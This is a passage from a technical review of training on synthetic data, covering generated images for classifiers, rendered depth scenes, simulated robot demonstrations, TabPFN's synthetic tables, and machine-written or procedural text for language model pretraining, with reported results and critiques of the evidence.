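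In a comparison on ImageNet-100 with equal numbers of pictures and training steps, the guidance raised accuracy from 61.6% to 68.0%. Stronger guidance lowered accuracy to 66.9%, probably because some of the pictures became too strange to be useful. The timing of the selection also matters, because pictures that the classifier got wrong when they joined the training set had often been easier for it earlier. A set of hard examples chosen at the start would therefore soon be out of date.

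Deliberate Practice greatly reduces the number of generated pictures needed but closes little of the accuracy gap with real data. On the full ImageNet, a classifier trained this way on 9.1 million generated pictures reached 55.1% accuracy, compared with 54% for an earlier method that used 64 million. The same type of network trained on 1.3 million real photographs reached 82.6%.

The method also uses real data, since its stopping rule relies on 50,000 labelled ImageNet photographs that a developer could have used for training instead. The classifier shows little sign of having overfitted to them, as it scored 55.7% on ImageNet's real training photographs, which it had never seen.

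### Generating from representations of real pictures

Karthikeyan, Unger and Eilertsen (2026), in *Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Guided Training Data Generation*, did beat a baseline trained on real data. In their method, an encoder network summarises each of the 130,000 photographs in ImageNet-100 as a list of several hundred numbers, called a representation. A diffusion model then learns to turn representations back into pictures. Starting from the same representation with different random noise produces different pictures with similar content.

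A ResNet-50 trained on the real photographs scored 77.3%. The best result with an equal number of generated pictures was 70.0%. Generated sets three times the size of the real set beat the baseline when the diffusion model received representations from the encoders DINOv2 or DINOv3, and accuracy with DINOv2 reached 79.3% at four times the size of the real set. With representations from CLIP, accuracy stayed just below the baseline, at 76.3%. A diffusion model that received only class labels never exceeded 68.5%, so most of the improvement over ordinary generation came from the representations.

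The experiment used real data in several ways. The diffusion model trained on the same 130,000 photographs as the baseline, and each generated picture started from the representation of one of them. The encoders had also learned from other pictures, and DINOv2's training set contained 142 million, according to Singh and colleagues. Some of what the encoders learned may have reached the other classifier through the generated pictures, while the baseline classifier had no access to it. The result therefore does not show that a classifier can learn without real pictures.

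Mixup, a standard technique that blends pairs of training pictures and their labels, also improved the baseline, raising accuracy to 81.6% using only the real photographs. This was higher than any result Karthikeyan and colleagues obtained from generated pictures alone. Their method could still be useful where privacy rules prevent an organisation from sharing its pictures. But they didn't test whether the generated pictures reveal the originals, which is a real possibility when each one starts from a particular photograph.

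### Results on shifted test sets

Networks trained on generated pictures sometimes do better under distribution shift than networks trained on photographs. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues tested their largest model on four shifted versions of ImageNet, including ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are unusually hard for classifiers.

| Test set | Trained on photographs | Trained with Deliberate Practice |
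|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.6% | 55.1% |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs) | 70.9% | 49.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 44.6% | 57.2% |
| ImageNet-A (hard photographs) | 29.4% | 13.4% |

The gains occur only on sketches and renditions. They don't depend on Deliberate Practice, because the earlier method with 64 million pictures also beat real data on ImageNet-R, at 52.5%. They probably occur because Stable Diffusion learned from web pictures that include many drawings and paintings, so some of its output resembles them. This would match what Mayilvahanan and colleagues found for CLIP, whose accuracy on renditions depended heavily on having renditions in its training data. If so, the generated training pictures probably cover more of the target distribution, and the network's scores are weak evidence of how well it generalises to unfamiliar styles.

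Singh and colleagues found that damaged pictures reduced accuracy more in networks trained on generated pictures than in those trained on photographs. They tested ten corruptions, including blur, snow and compression. A vision transformer trained on photographs kept 70% of its ordinary accuracy, while one trained on generated pictures kept 50%. For CLIP, the figures were 67% and 43%. Singh and colleagues suggest that real photographs already contain some blur and noise, whereas generated ones are too clean for a network to learn to cope with it.

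Networks trained on generated pictures did no worse on some measures. They relied more on shape than texture when the two conflicted, though Kim and colleagues have since questioned that kind of test. Changing the background affected them about as much as it affected networks trained on photographs. SynCLR did well on several measures and scored 80.5% on ordinary ImageNet, but the layer that turned its features into class labels was trained on real ImageNet photographs.

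### Mixing generated and real pictures

Adding real pictures removes much of this weakness. Singh and colleagues compared versions of CLIP trained on 371 million pictures. The versions trained on real pictures and on a random mix of real and generated pictures both reached 66% accuracy on ImageNet, while the version trained only on generated pictures reached 55%. Under corruption, the two versions trained with real pictures kept 52% of their accuracy, and the other kept 31%. The version trained on the mix also had the best-calibrated confidence. Generated pictures therefore replaced some real ones without lowering these scores. The benefit may be modest, because training on 256 million real pictures alone gave 65% accuracy.

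In *Auditing and Generating Synthetic Data with Controllable Trust Trade-offs* (2023), a ResNet-50 trained on both real and generated ImageNet pictures was more robust to noisy test pictures than one trained on real pictures alone. The mixed sets were larger, so part of the benefit may come from having more data.

Adding generated pictures to a good real dataset can also reduce accuracy. When Geng and colleagues added them to their 139,000 retrieved aircraft pictures, accuracy was lower than with the retrieved pictures alone. Shidani and colleagues' theory includes this risk, because a larger share of synthetic data gives the generator's mistakes more influence. Karthikeyan and colleagues, however, saw a gain with a generator that had trained on the target dataset. Real photographs plus twice as many generated ones gave 82.2% accuracy, compared with 81.6% for Mixup on the photographs alone.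 That difference is about 32 of the 5,000 test pictures, too few to establish that generated pictures are better than Mixup.

The case for mixing real and generated pictures is stronger when some classes have few real examples. Chen, Zhang and Romero-Soriano (2025), in *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough for Effective Training Image Generation*, used a version of ImageNet in which most classes have around 20 training pictures. They gave an existing generator the class name and a real picture, which helps prevent errors such as generating the wrong meaning of an ambiguous class name. For more variety, they combined the representations of two real pictures from the same class and randomly deleted parts of the result. Training batches were half real and half generated. In a smaller trial with 90 classes, the combined representations raised accuracy by about 4 points over using a single unaltered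 picture, and by about 8 points for the rarest classes.

Developers can also try to discard or down-weight harmful generated pictures. One approach trains a second network to weight each picture, raising the weight when learning from that picture also lowers the loss on real validation data. *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (Du, Zhao and Li, 2026) found that a simple version of this approach did no better than weighting all pictures equally. A few pictures in each batch tended to receive most of the weight, which made the second network's updates very noisy. Larger batches and information about where each picture lies relative to the real and generated data raised accuracy by an average of 5.49% over training without selection. The approach still requires labelled real pictures for validation.

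## Where has training in simulation alone worked on real tasks?

Networks trained on simulated data have matched or beaten networks trained on real data at estimating depth from a photograph, moving objects with a robot arm, and predicting one column of a small table from the others. In each case a program computes the training labels, so they don't contain the mistakes that text-to-image models make. However, most of the vision and robot networks start from weights learned on real pictures, and only their later training uses simulated data alone.

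### Depth from rendered scenes

A monocular depth network estimates the distance to the surface at each pixel of a single photograph. Rendered scenes avoid several errors that make correct labels hard to get for real photographs. Depth sensors misread glass, stereo matching (which compares two views of a scene) fails on blank walls and repeated patterns, and methods that compare frames from a moving camera fail when something in the scene moves. *Depth Anything V2* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2024) adds that real depth maps often blur the edges of objects.

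Yang and colleagues isolated the effect of the labels by training two networks on the same photographs from DIML, a real dataset. One network used the original depth labels, and the other used depth estimated by a model that had learned depth only from rendered scenes. On KITTI, a set of real driving scenes, the average error was 12.2% of the true distance with the original labels and 9.9% with the estimated ones.

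The rendered scenes did not have to look much like the target. Training on 60,000 rendered pictures of indoor rooms gave an error of 8.6% on KITTI's real streets, while training on 20,000 rendered pictures of streets gave 10.2%. The indoor set was three times as large, which may explain part of its advantage. The rooms may also have been useful because perspective, overlap and relative size indicate distance in a bedroom as well as on a road.

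Appearance still affects how well training in simulation transfers to real images. Yang and colleagues trained depth networks on rendered images alone, starting from four families of pretrained image encoders. Only the largest version of DINOv2, which had already learned from real images, gave satisfactory results on real photographs. Even this network misjudged the distance of clouds and placed people's heads at a different depth from their bodies, because the rendered scenes had little variety in their skies and contained few people.

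To fill these gaps, the team trained a large "teacher" network on 595,000 synthetic pictures and had it estimate depth for 62 million unlabelled photographs. Smaller "student" networks then learned from the photographs and the teacher's estimates. The team excluded from this training the 10% of each photograph where the student's estimates differed most from the teacher's, on the assumption that the teacher was probably wrong there.

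The smallest student had an error of 10.4% on KITTI when trained only on synthetic pictures and 7.8% when trained on the teacher's labels for real photographs. A larger student's error fell from 8.1% to 7.4%. The teacher's error was 7.5%. Small networks therefore gained most from the real photographs, but none of the networks was trained on real depth measurements.

These networks' advantage over their predecessors is harder to measure. Depth Anything V1, which had trained on labelled real photographs, scored about the same as V2 on five standard tests. Yang and colleagues argue that the labels in these tests are too noisy to reveal the gains from a more precise network, and they show wrong labels for mirrors and thin structures in one of the tests. They built their own test, in which a network must pick the closer of two points in a picture. A V2 student scored 97.1% and V1 scored 88.5%.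 The team chose what this test would measure, so it is not neutral evidence. A separate challenge on transparent surfaces supports their claim, with scores of 83.6% for V2 and 53.5% for V1.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Anything 3*, kept the synthetic teacher and expanded its training data from five datasets to 20. The teacher estimates only relative depth, so its output has no units. To convert it to real distances, the researchers find the scale s and shift t that best fit whatever measurements exist for a photograph:

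minimise Σ (s · d + t − D)²

where d is the teacher's estimate at a pixel, D is the measured distance, and the sum covers the pixels with usable measurements. Suppose the estimates at two pixels are 0.2 and 0.5 and a sensor measures 2 m and 3.5 m. Then s is 5 and t is 1, so a third pixel with an estimate of 0.3 is 2.5 m away, even if the sensor recorded nothing there. The real measurements supply the overall scale, and the synthetic teacher supplies the detail.

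The main Depth Anything 3 model also estimates camera positions. Lin and colleagues consider real data crucial for that task and trained the model on a mixture of real and synthetic scenes. A separate model for single pictures learned only from the teacher's labels on otherwise unlabelled pictures, and it reached state-of-the-art results on standard depth tests.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (*PXDepth*, 2026) went back to training the final network on synthetic depth data alone, using 13 datasets. They report finer detail than earlier networks and competitive overall accuracy on real scenes. Their encoder started from the weights of MoGe-2, an existing depth model, so the synthetic data doesn't fully account for these results.

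"Synthetic" is also a loose label for some of these datasets. BlendedMVS contributed 115,000 of the 595,000 images that trained the V2 teacher, and its scenes are 3D reconstructions of real places. Lin and colleagues list it as 3D reconstruction in one table but count it as synthetic in the teacher's training data.

Generated pictures have worked less well than rendered ones for training depth networks. *MMDiff* (2026) describes an image generator that produces depth maps along with its pictures. A depth network trained only on its output had an error of 19.4% on real scenes, compared with 13.9% for one trained on 2,400 real examples. Training on the generated pictures and then fine-tuning on the real examples reduced the error to 12.2%. The generated depth labels were themselves estimates, so the synthetic data had no advantage in precision to offset its differences from real photographs.

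### Rendered objects and brain scans

Exact labels alone do not ensure that a network trained on rendered pictures will work on real ones. Tang and Jia (2023), in *A New Benchmark*, used the 3D program Blender to render objects from ten classes with random camera positions, lighting, surface textures and backgrounds. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures without repeating any reached 98.2% accuracy on new rendered pictures and 25.0% on real ones. Strong augmentation, which randomly crops and recolours the training pictures, raised accuracy on real pictures to 42.8%.

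More training data did not close the gap between accuracy on rendered and real pictures. Tang and Jia trained without augmentation and kept doubling the training set, up to 12.8 million pictures. Accuracy on rendered pictures became almost perfect, but accuracy on real ones barely rose over the last four set sizes. The evidence for a similar limit with larger models is less clear. Tang and Jia write in their introduction that extra capacity brought no more benefit, but their results show gains that shrank as models grew from 18 million to 207 million weights.

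This ceiling applied to networks that started from random weights and learned from one rendering method. On an older rendered dataset with the same ten classes, a ResNet-50 scored 23.9% on real photographs without pretraining and 57.1% after pretraining on ImageNet. An adaptation method that also used unlabelled photographs from the target set raised accuracy to 69.0%. ImageNet contains labelled photographs of all ten classes, so the pretrained network had already learned to recognise real examples.

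Rendering probably helped less here than in depth estimation because people can label photographs of buses and chairs correctly. The exact labels were therefore little better than ordinary ones, and did little to offset the accuracy lost by training on unrealistic pictures.

In a more successful example from medical imaging, Billot, Greve and colleagues (2023, *SynthSeg*) trained a network to outline brain structures in scans. They generated synthetic training scans from maps of real people's brains, which label the structure at every point. They deformed the maps at random, filled each structure with a random shade of grey, and varied the blur and resolution. Many of the resulting images look unlike any real scan. Because the brightness of each structure was random, the network had to rely on shape and arrangement, which change little between scanners. It worked on several types of MRI scan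 and on CT scans without retraining.

### Domain randomisation for robots

SynthSeg and Tang and Jia's renderer both use domain randomisation, which means varying a simulator's settings so widely that the real world falls within the range seen in training. In robotics, the network being trained is called a policy, and it chooses the robot's actions from camera images and joint positions. The procedure is:

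1. Choose a range for each uncertain setting, such as friction, an object's mass, the lighting or the camera's position.
2. At the start of each episode, draw a random value for every setting.
3. Let the policy attempt the task, or let a scripted expert demonstrate it, and update the policy's weights.
4. After many episodes, run the same policy on the real robot without further training.

If ξ stands for the settings, p(ξ) for their distribution and θ for the policy's weights, training looks for the θ that maximises

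E over ξ ~ p(ξ) of [ success of policy θ in a simulator with settings ξ ]

The developer does not need to know the real friction or mass, as long as the chosen ranges include them. The ranges are meant to provide the coverage that Odunlami and colleagues' guarantee requires. If they are very wide, the policy may become too cautious because it must work in every setting. For instance, it may grip every object as if it were slippery. A policy with some memory can do better by estimating the friction from how the object has moved so far. Randomisation also can't supply a mechanism that the simulator leaves out, so varying the friction of a rigid block won't make it fold like a towel.

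Early results showed that training on crude simulated images could be enough for a real task. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, trained a network on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. In 2019 OpenAI described a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube after training in simulation. The training program automatically widened the range of each simulation setting as the policy improved. The hand finished 60% of attempts that needed 15 face rotations and 20% of those that needed 26. A conventional algorithm worked out which faces to turn, and the policy only had to carry out the moves.

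### System identification and co-training

System identification adjusts the simulator to match one particular robot. Engineers send the same commands to the real robot and the simulated one, then choose the settings that make the two movements agree:

minimise over ξ: Σ ‖ real position at time t − simulated position at time t with settings ξ ‖²

If the simulated arm keeps swinging after the real one has stopped, for example, this procedure raises the damping in the simulated joints. The procedure needs measurements from the real robot and can only tune settings that the simulator already has. Developers can combine it with domain randomisation by measuring what they can and randomising over the remaining uncertainty.

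Co-training mixes simulated demonstrations with some real ones and trains the policy to minimise a weighted sum of its losses on the two sets. Ben-David and colleagues analysed the same kind of mixture. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that adding simulated demonstrations improved performance on real tasks by an average of 38%, even when the simulation differed noticeably from the real setting.

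### Recent results on real robots

*MolmoB0T* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, challenges the view of many roboticists that simulation needs to be supplemented with at least some real robot data. Its training set contains 1.7 million simulated demonstrations, in scenes drawn from more than 200,000 virtual interiors. Scripted planners with access to every object's position generated the demonstrations. The simulator randomised lighting, textures, friction, joint damping and cameras, and it added noise to the planners' actions so that the data would include slightly wrong movements and their consequences. Some demonstrations include a failed grasp followed by another try, and training gave these retries three times the usual weight.

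The researchers tested each policy in 120 real pick-and-place trials, in four rooms at two institutions. Their main policy, MolmoBot, succeeded in 79.2% of its trials. The comparison policy, π0.5, succeeded in 39.2%, although its developers had trained it on more than 10,000 hours of real robot data and fine-tuned it on data from the same type of arm.

The two policies also have different designs, so better training data does not explain the whole difference. The researchers therefore trained a policy with the design of π0, an older version of the comparison policy, on their simulated data. It succeeded 46.5% of the time, significantly better than the original π0, which is good evidence that the simulated data is valuable. But it scored about 33 percentage points lower than MolmoBot, which was trained in the same simulator. MolmoBot's vision-language model, pretrained on images, video and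 text, may explain much of that gap. None of the policies trained in simulation was trained on data from a real robot, but all had an image encoder pretrained on other images.

Opening doors was much harder. A policy trained only for this task succeeded 77.7% of the time in simulation. On a real robot, it grasped the handle in four of nine trials and opened the door in two. Hardware faults affected some attempts, and with only nine trials, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of opening the door is wide, from about 6% to 55%.

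In the same study, real picking success rose as the number of demonstrations increased from 10,000 to 50,000. Adding object classes improved results in simulation but hardly at all on the real arm, and adding virtual rooms made little difference in either. This experiment gave each policy only 30 real trials, so it could easily have missed an effect of ten percentage points.

Simulated data can also beat a small set of real demonstrations by covering more situations. *Zero-HLM* (2026) fine-tuned the same pretrained robot model on different sets of demonstrations for tasks in which a humanoid robot had to walk to a table and handle objects there. Over three tasks, 100 simulated demonstrations per task gave a success rate of 43.3%, close to the 46.7% from 100 real ones. With 800 simulated demonstrations, the rate rose to 66.7%. When the researchers changed the robot's starting point, the table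 or the objects, a policy trained on more varied simulations succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 23% for the policy trained on real demonstrations. The real demonstrations didn't cover those changes, so this result is stronger evidence that covering more situations helps than that simulated data is better than equally varied real data.

Other studies have found much lower success rates. *AffordSim* (2026) tested five policies on four tasks with a real arm, with ten trials per task. The best policy averaged 25%. It placed a banana on a plate in four trials out of ten, but hung a mug on a rack only once. A simple imitation policy failed all 40 trials. In *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026), training on about 800 simulated demonstrations per task gave an average success rate of 35%, again with ten trials per task. This was higher than the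 rate for a policy trained on 10 or 50 real demonstrations, but that policy also had a different design.

One way to reduce the gap between simulation and reality is to give the policy a geometric description of the scene, in the same form in both, so that it doesn't have to interpret images. *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026) takes this approach. Its policy succeeded in 21 of 24 real trials and recovered from a missed grasp in two of them. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 69% to 96%, and the researchers call the experiment a feasibility study. The approach also relies on another system to work out the geometry correctly, which is a hard part of the problem.

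Simulators can be useful for comparing policies even when they overestimate success. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) tested five policies on the same 45 object layouts in simulation and on a real arm. All five did better in simulation, but they ranked in the same order in both settings. Some of the differences were small, however. On the real arm, the best policy succeeded 29 times and another succeeded 24 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

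### TabPFN and prior-fitted networks

Many prediction problems use tables, such as a list of patients with their measurements and diagnoses. The standard tools, such as XGBoost and CatBoost, combine many small decision trees and must be trained again for each table. TabPFN is a transformer that is trained once, on millions of synthetic tables. A user gives it the labelled rows of a real table along with the rows to predict, and it outputs the predictions in a single pass without changing its weights.

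TabPFN is a prior-fitted network. As *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains, the developer first specifies a prior, which is a distribution over the processes that might have produced a table. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a data-generating process φ from the prior.
2. Use φ to generate a table.
3. Show the network some rows with their labels and other rows without them.
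4. Update the weights so that the network gives the hidden labels a higher probability.

Most of TabPFN's processes are structural causal models. Each is a random network in which a variable's value is a random function of the variables that influence it, plus noise. The program makes one variable the label and uses others as the features. According to *TabClustPFN* (2026), the processes also imitate complications of real tables, such as uneven noise and a mix of numbers and categories, and training used about 130 million synthetic datasets.

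Let D be the labelled rows, x a new row and y its label. If the prior is right, the best possible prediction is

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) · p(φ | D) dφ

This formula averages the predictions of all possible processes, weighting each one by its probability given the labelled rows. Calculating the integral directly is impractical for any realistic prior. If the network predicts q when the correct distribution is p, its expected loss is the entropy of p plus the KL divergence from p to q, a measure of how far apart they are. The divergence is zero only when q equals p, so training can move the network's output towards the Bayesian prediction by lowering the loss, without calculating the integral.

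Suppose half of all coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. After two heads, the odds are 81 to 1 that the coin is the first kind, so the probability of another head is about 89%. A network trained on millions of sequences from such coins will learn to output roughly 89% after two heads, although nobody has programmed Bayes' rule into it.

Hollmann, Müller and colleagues presented the second version of TabPFN in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (*Nature*, 2025). They compared it with tree-based and other methods on 29 real classification datasets and 28 regression datasets, where the label is a number. In classification, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds on average and outperformed an ensemble of the strongest other methods tuned for four hours.

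This result applies to small tables. *Systematic Study of Proton, Two-Proton, Alpha, and Cluster Radioactivity Half-Lives* (2026), which used TabPFN in nuclear physics, gives the model's limits as 10,000 rows and 500 features. TabPFN-2.5, released in 2025, raised them to 50,000 rows and 2,000 features.

Three reviews of the field show that some later models use real tables in pretraining and others do not: *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) and the related-work survey in *Shaping the Prior* (2026). *Seldon TFM family* (2026) covers two other recent models.

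| Model | Tables used in pretraining |
|---|---|
| TabPFN, versions 1 and 2 | Synthetic only |
| Real-TabPFN | Synthetic, then real tables from OpenML and Kaggle |
| TabPFN-2.5 | Synthetic only, or synthetic followed by real tables, depending on the version |
| TabICL and TabICLv2 | Synthetic only |
| Seldon-Mini and Seldon | Synthetic only |
| TabDPT | Real only |

TabICL extended the method to tables with 500,000 rows, so synthetic pretraining is not limited to very small datasets. Real-TabPFN kept the design of TabPFN's second version but continued training it on real tables. This improved its classification results, so the synthetic prior must have missed something useful about real tables. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* concludes that no single generator is likely to cover all real tables, and describes newer models as using increasingly varied priors.

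*Shaping the Prior* notes that the second version of TabPFN changed the architecture and the prior together, so the published comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from better synthetic data. The prior affects the model's confidence as well as its accuracy. For example, if real data is much noisier than most of the synthetic tables, the model may be too sure of its predictions.

### Coverage, labels and stable rules

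The depth, robot and table experiments differ in three ways that affect transfer: how much of the target distribution the synthetic data covers, how exact its labels are, and whether an input has the same correct answer in the synthetic data and in the real world.

| | Coverage of the target | Exactness of labels | Stability of the input-label relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Broad, with gaps such as skies and people | Exact at every pixel | High, because perspective works the same way in a renderer |
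| Robots | Good for rigid objects, poor for cloth and complex contact | Exact for the simulated world | Depends on how accurate the physics is |
| Tables | Depends on the prior | Exact for each invented process | The model learns the relation from real labelled rows |

Depth estimation has the best conditions for training in simulation. Synthetic labels are more accurate than real ones and the geometry is correct, so the remaining weakness is coverage of real scenes, which unlabelled photographs can improve. Tang and Jia's renderer also gave exact labels for the objects it drew, but their networks did badly on real pictures. The most likely reason is missing coverage, since pretraining on real photographs more than doubled accuracy in the related experiment.

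In robotics, the correct action can differ between simulation and reality. A grip that holds a mug in simulation may drop it in reality if the simulated friction is too high. This is a form of concept shift, and better textures or more rooms would not correct it. Randomising friction helps because the policy has to learn a grip that works across a range of friction values. Randomisation is harder for a door latch or a piece of cloth, because the simulator's equations may be wrong as well as its values.

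TabPFN avoids this problem by learning a procedure for making predictions instead of a fixed rule. Its training does not have to cover how blood pressure relates to a particular disease, because the user supplies records of real patients with known diagnoses. In this respect its task is easier than that of depth and robot networks, which usually have no labelled examples from the target when in use. The advantage disappears if the labelled rows come from a different population than the rows to be predicted, such as patients at another hospital.

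## Does machine-written text help on tasks it was not written for?

Machine-written text can improve a language model's performance on documents and tasks that its designers did not have in mind. The evidence is strongest for text that restates real documents, especially when the model also trains on the originals. Most of this evidence comes from models with 3 billion weights or fewer, far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

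### What generated text can add

Developers make machine-written text by having a language model rewrite existing documents, having it write new material such as textbook chapters, or running a short program that produces sequences of symbols with no natural-language content.

Let W be the facts about the world, R the real text a generator learned from and S the text it writes. If S depends on W only through R, then

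I(W; S) ≤ I(W; R)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. This rule, the data-processing inequality, is why generated text, like generated pictures, can't contain more information than its sources. It does not limit how much a new network gains from S, because a network with limited training extracts only part of what its data contains. The new network may also have seen less real text than the generator.

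A faithful rewrite adds no facts, but it can state existing ones more clearly and in more than one form. New textbook chapters can pass on facts that the model that wrote them learned elsewhere, along with its mistakes. Symbol sequences contain no facts about the world, so they can only teach operations, such as copying a list or matching brackets, that may also be useful for text.

### Rewritten pages and textbooks

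Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, compared rewriting with textbook generation by training more than 1,000 models on up to 200 billion tokens. Their real data was unfiltered text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A language model with 7 billion weights rewrote some of these pages as clear, encyclopaedia-style prose or as questions and answers. It also wrote textbook chapters on topics sampled from the archive. They measured each trained model's loss on documents from Wikipedia and from 14 domains of the Pile, a collection of English text from many sources. Loss is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability.

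Models trained only on rewritten pages learned no faster than models trained on ordinary web text. Models trained on one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster at large data budgets. Training on textbooks alone gave a clearly higher loss. A model trained on one-third textbooks overtook one trained on web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a model trained on two-thirds textbooks stayed behind.

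The best share of rewritten prose was about 30% at every scale tested. The best share of questions and answers fell from about 50% in small runs towards 30% in larger ones, and the best share of textbooks was often below 5% in small runs. These figures are rough, because the detailed search included shares of 20% and 50% but nothing between them. Shidani and colleagues' theory of mixing ratios also predicts an optimum between the extremes.

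Ordinary web text had word frequencies closest to those of the test documents, yet it gave a higher loss than the best mixtures, so greater similarity to the tests does not explain why mixtures did better. Text from a generator with 8 billion weights was better training data than text from one with 3 billion, but a generator with 70 billion brought no further improvement, and its rewritten prose gave worse results. Adamkiewicz and colleagues similarly found that newer image generators produced worse training pictures. Kang and colleagues measured only loss, so their results don't show whether the models also became better at answering questions or reasoning.

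Microsoft's phi models, released from 2023 onwards, made textbook-style training data well known. They scored highly on benchmarks for their size, but critics suspected that the generated exercises resembled the benchmark questions. For phi-1, a coding model, Microsoft's researchers removed exercises similar to those in the HumanEval coding test and retrained the model. They reported that it still beat StarCoder, a much larger model. This answers the concern about near-copies, but the remaining exercises could still have been similar in style to the test problems. Similarly, sketches remained in CLIP's training data after researchers removed close matches to the test pictures.

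According to Kang and colleagues, the developers of phi-4 later argued that such data mainly helps reasoning at large training budgets, and acknowledged weaker factual knowledge and more made-up facts. Kang and colleagues' poor results with textbooks are consistent with this, but they don't refute the case for phi, because the study used different textbooks and did not test reasoning.

### Getting more from a small corpus

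Developers who run short of real text can train on it repeatedly, but the benefit soon fades. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, developed a method called SynPro to get more from the same documents. It repeats three steps:

1. Train the language model on the real documents and generated versions of them until its loss on a separate reference set stops improving.
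2. Use reinforcement learning to update the generator, rewarding text that is well written, faithful to its source and useful to the current language model.
3. Generate a new version of every document, add these to the training set and resume training.

The generator either rephrases a document or reformats it, for example as a question and answer. To measure how useful a generated text x is, SynPro calculates

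usefulness of x = (loss on x now) − (loss on x after training a copy of the model on the reference set)

This works because a small update on x lowers the loss on the reference set by about as much as a small update on the reference set lowers the loss on x. One update to the copy is therefore enough to score every generated text.

Yu and Xiong gave their models a tenth of the text that standard estimates recommend for models of that size. The table shows results for a model with 1.1 billion weights trained on 2.2 billion tokens of real text from DCLM, a filtered web collection. RePro, an earlier method by the same researchers, rephrases documents without adapting to what the model has learned.

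| Test | Repeated real text | RePro | SynPro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on nine question sets | 51.7% | 53.2% | 55.8% |
| Loss on new DCLM text | 2.855 | 2.815 | 2.771 |
| Loss on C4, another web collection | 3.359 | 3.299 | 3.242 |
| Loss on the Pile | 2.923 | 2.849 | 2.772 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 35.8% | 37.7% | 40.1% |
| COPA (choosing a cause or effect) | 63.0% | 72.0% | 73.0% |
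| MMLU (exam questions) | 30.5% | 31.6% | 33.3% |

SynPro lowered perplexity more on unfamiliar collections than on new text from its training source, DCLM. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, fell by about 8% on DCLM, 11% on C4 and 14% on the Pile. The gain therefore extends to documents unlike those SynPro rewrote.

The gains on question sets may partly reflect targeting. The reference set was FLAN, a collection of tasks phrased as instructions, so the usefulness reward may favour text that prepares a model to answer questions. Yu and Xiong state that the reference set did not overlap with their downstream tests. The LAMBADA result and the losses on C4 and the Pile are stronger evidence of transfer because these tests use ordinary passages.

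SynPro scored 55.8% across the nine question sets, slightly above the 55.6% from training on new real text for the same number of tokens. The model trained on new real text did better on five of the nine. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, it scored 52.6% and SynPro scored 49.2%.

Knowledge from a better-trained generator seems to explain little of SynPro's benefit. The standard generator started from a released model, OLMo 2. In an experiment with a smaller language model, Yu and Xiong instead built the generator from their own model trained on repeated real text. Average accuracy was 49.8% with this generator, 50.3% with the standard one and 46.8% with repetition alone. Some outside information still entered through FLAN, which they used to prepare this generator, and through the models that judged its output.

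Without special training, the generator often added unsupported claims when it reformatted a document. A judging model rated 35% of its outputs as faithful, compared with 96% after training. The same judge also supplied the training reward, but a separate check of the names in each text showed an improvement too. Errors are also common when the generated data must have an exact structure. In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) had language models write sentences and their grammatical trees, and about 28% of the links between words needed changes to make the trees valid.

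### Training first on symbols

Procedural pretraining, also called pre-pretraining, trains a model on sequences generated by simple programs before training it on ordinary data. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) used tasks such as sorting a list, removing duplicates, combining two lists and continuing a string of balanced brackets. Before training on text or code, they replaced the model's learned symbol representations with random ones, so anything useful that carried over had to be in the layers that process the symbols.

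In small networks, the benefit depended on how well the first training task matched the second. Training first on balanced brackets raised accuracy from 10% to 98% on a task of finding one value among 30 labelled ones. When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the symbols within the best training sequences, the benefit disappeared, so the order of the symbols mattered and not just their frequencies. Some combinations did harm, such as training first on removing duplicates, which lowered accuracy on an addition task with reversed digits from 76% to 45%.

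Jiang and colleagues then trained larger models on web text, computer code and mathematics problems written partly in words. Training first on 2 to 4 million procedural tokens improved results on all three, although the later stage used between 655 million and 1.6 billion tokens. Models given this first stage needed only 55% of the web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics to reach the same loss as models trained without it. For web text, 2.1 million procedural tokens replaced about 295 million ordinary ones, or roughly 140 each.

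The improvement persisted with models of up to 1.3 billion weights and with up to 10.5 billion tokens of ordinary data. It also extended to some practical tasks. After procedural training, a code model with 124 million weights solved some short programming problems, while an otherwise identical model without that training solved none in up to 80 attempts per problem. These models saw little data by current standards, so longer training might teach the same operations without a procedural stage.

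A transformer has attention layers, which move information between positions, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Keeping only the procedurally trained attention layers worked best for pure code, while keeping only the feed-forward layers worked best for natural language. Jiang and colleagues can't yet explain the language result, because researchers usually associate feed-forward layers with stored facts, and procedural data contains none.

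### Epiplexity as a guide to useful data

Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Its definition considers every model P that fits within a compute budget T and finds the one that minimises

(length of P) + (length of the data when encoded with P)

Epiplexity is the length of this best model. Random noise has low epiplexity because a longer model doesn't help compress it. An endlessly repeated phrase also has low epiplexity because a very short model describes it completely.

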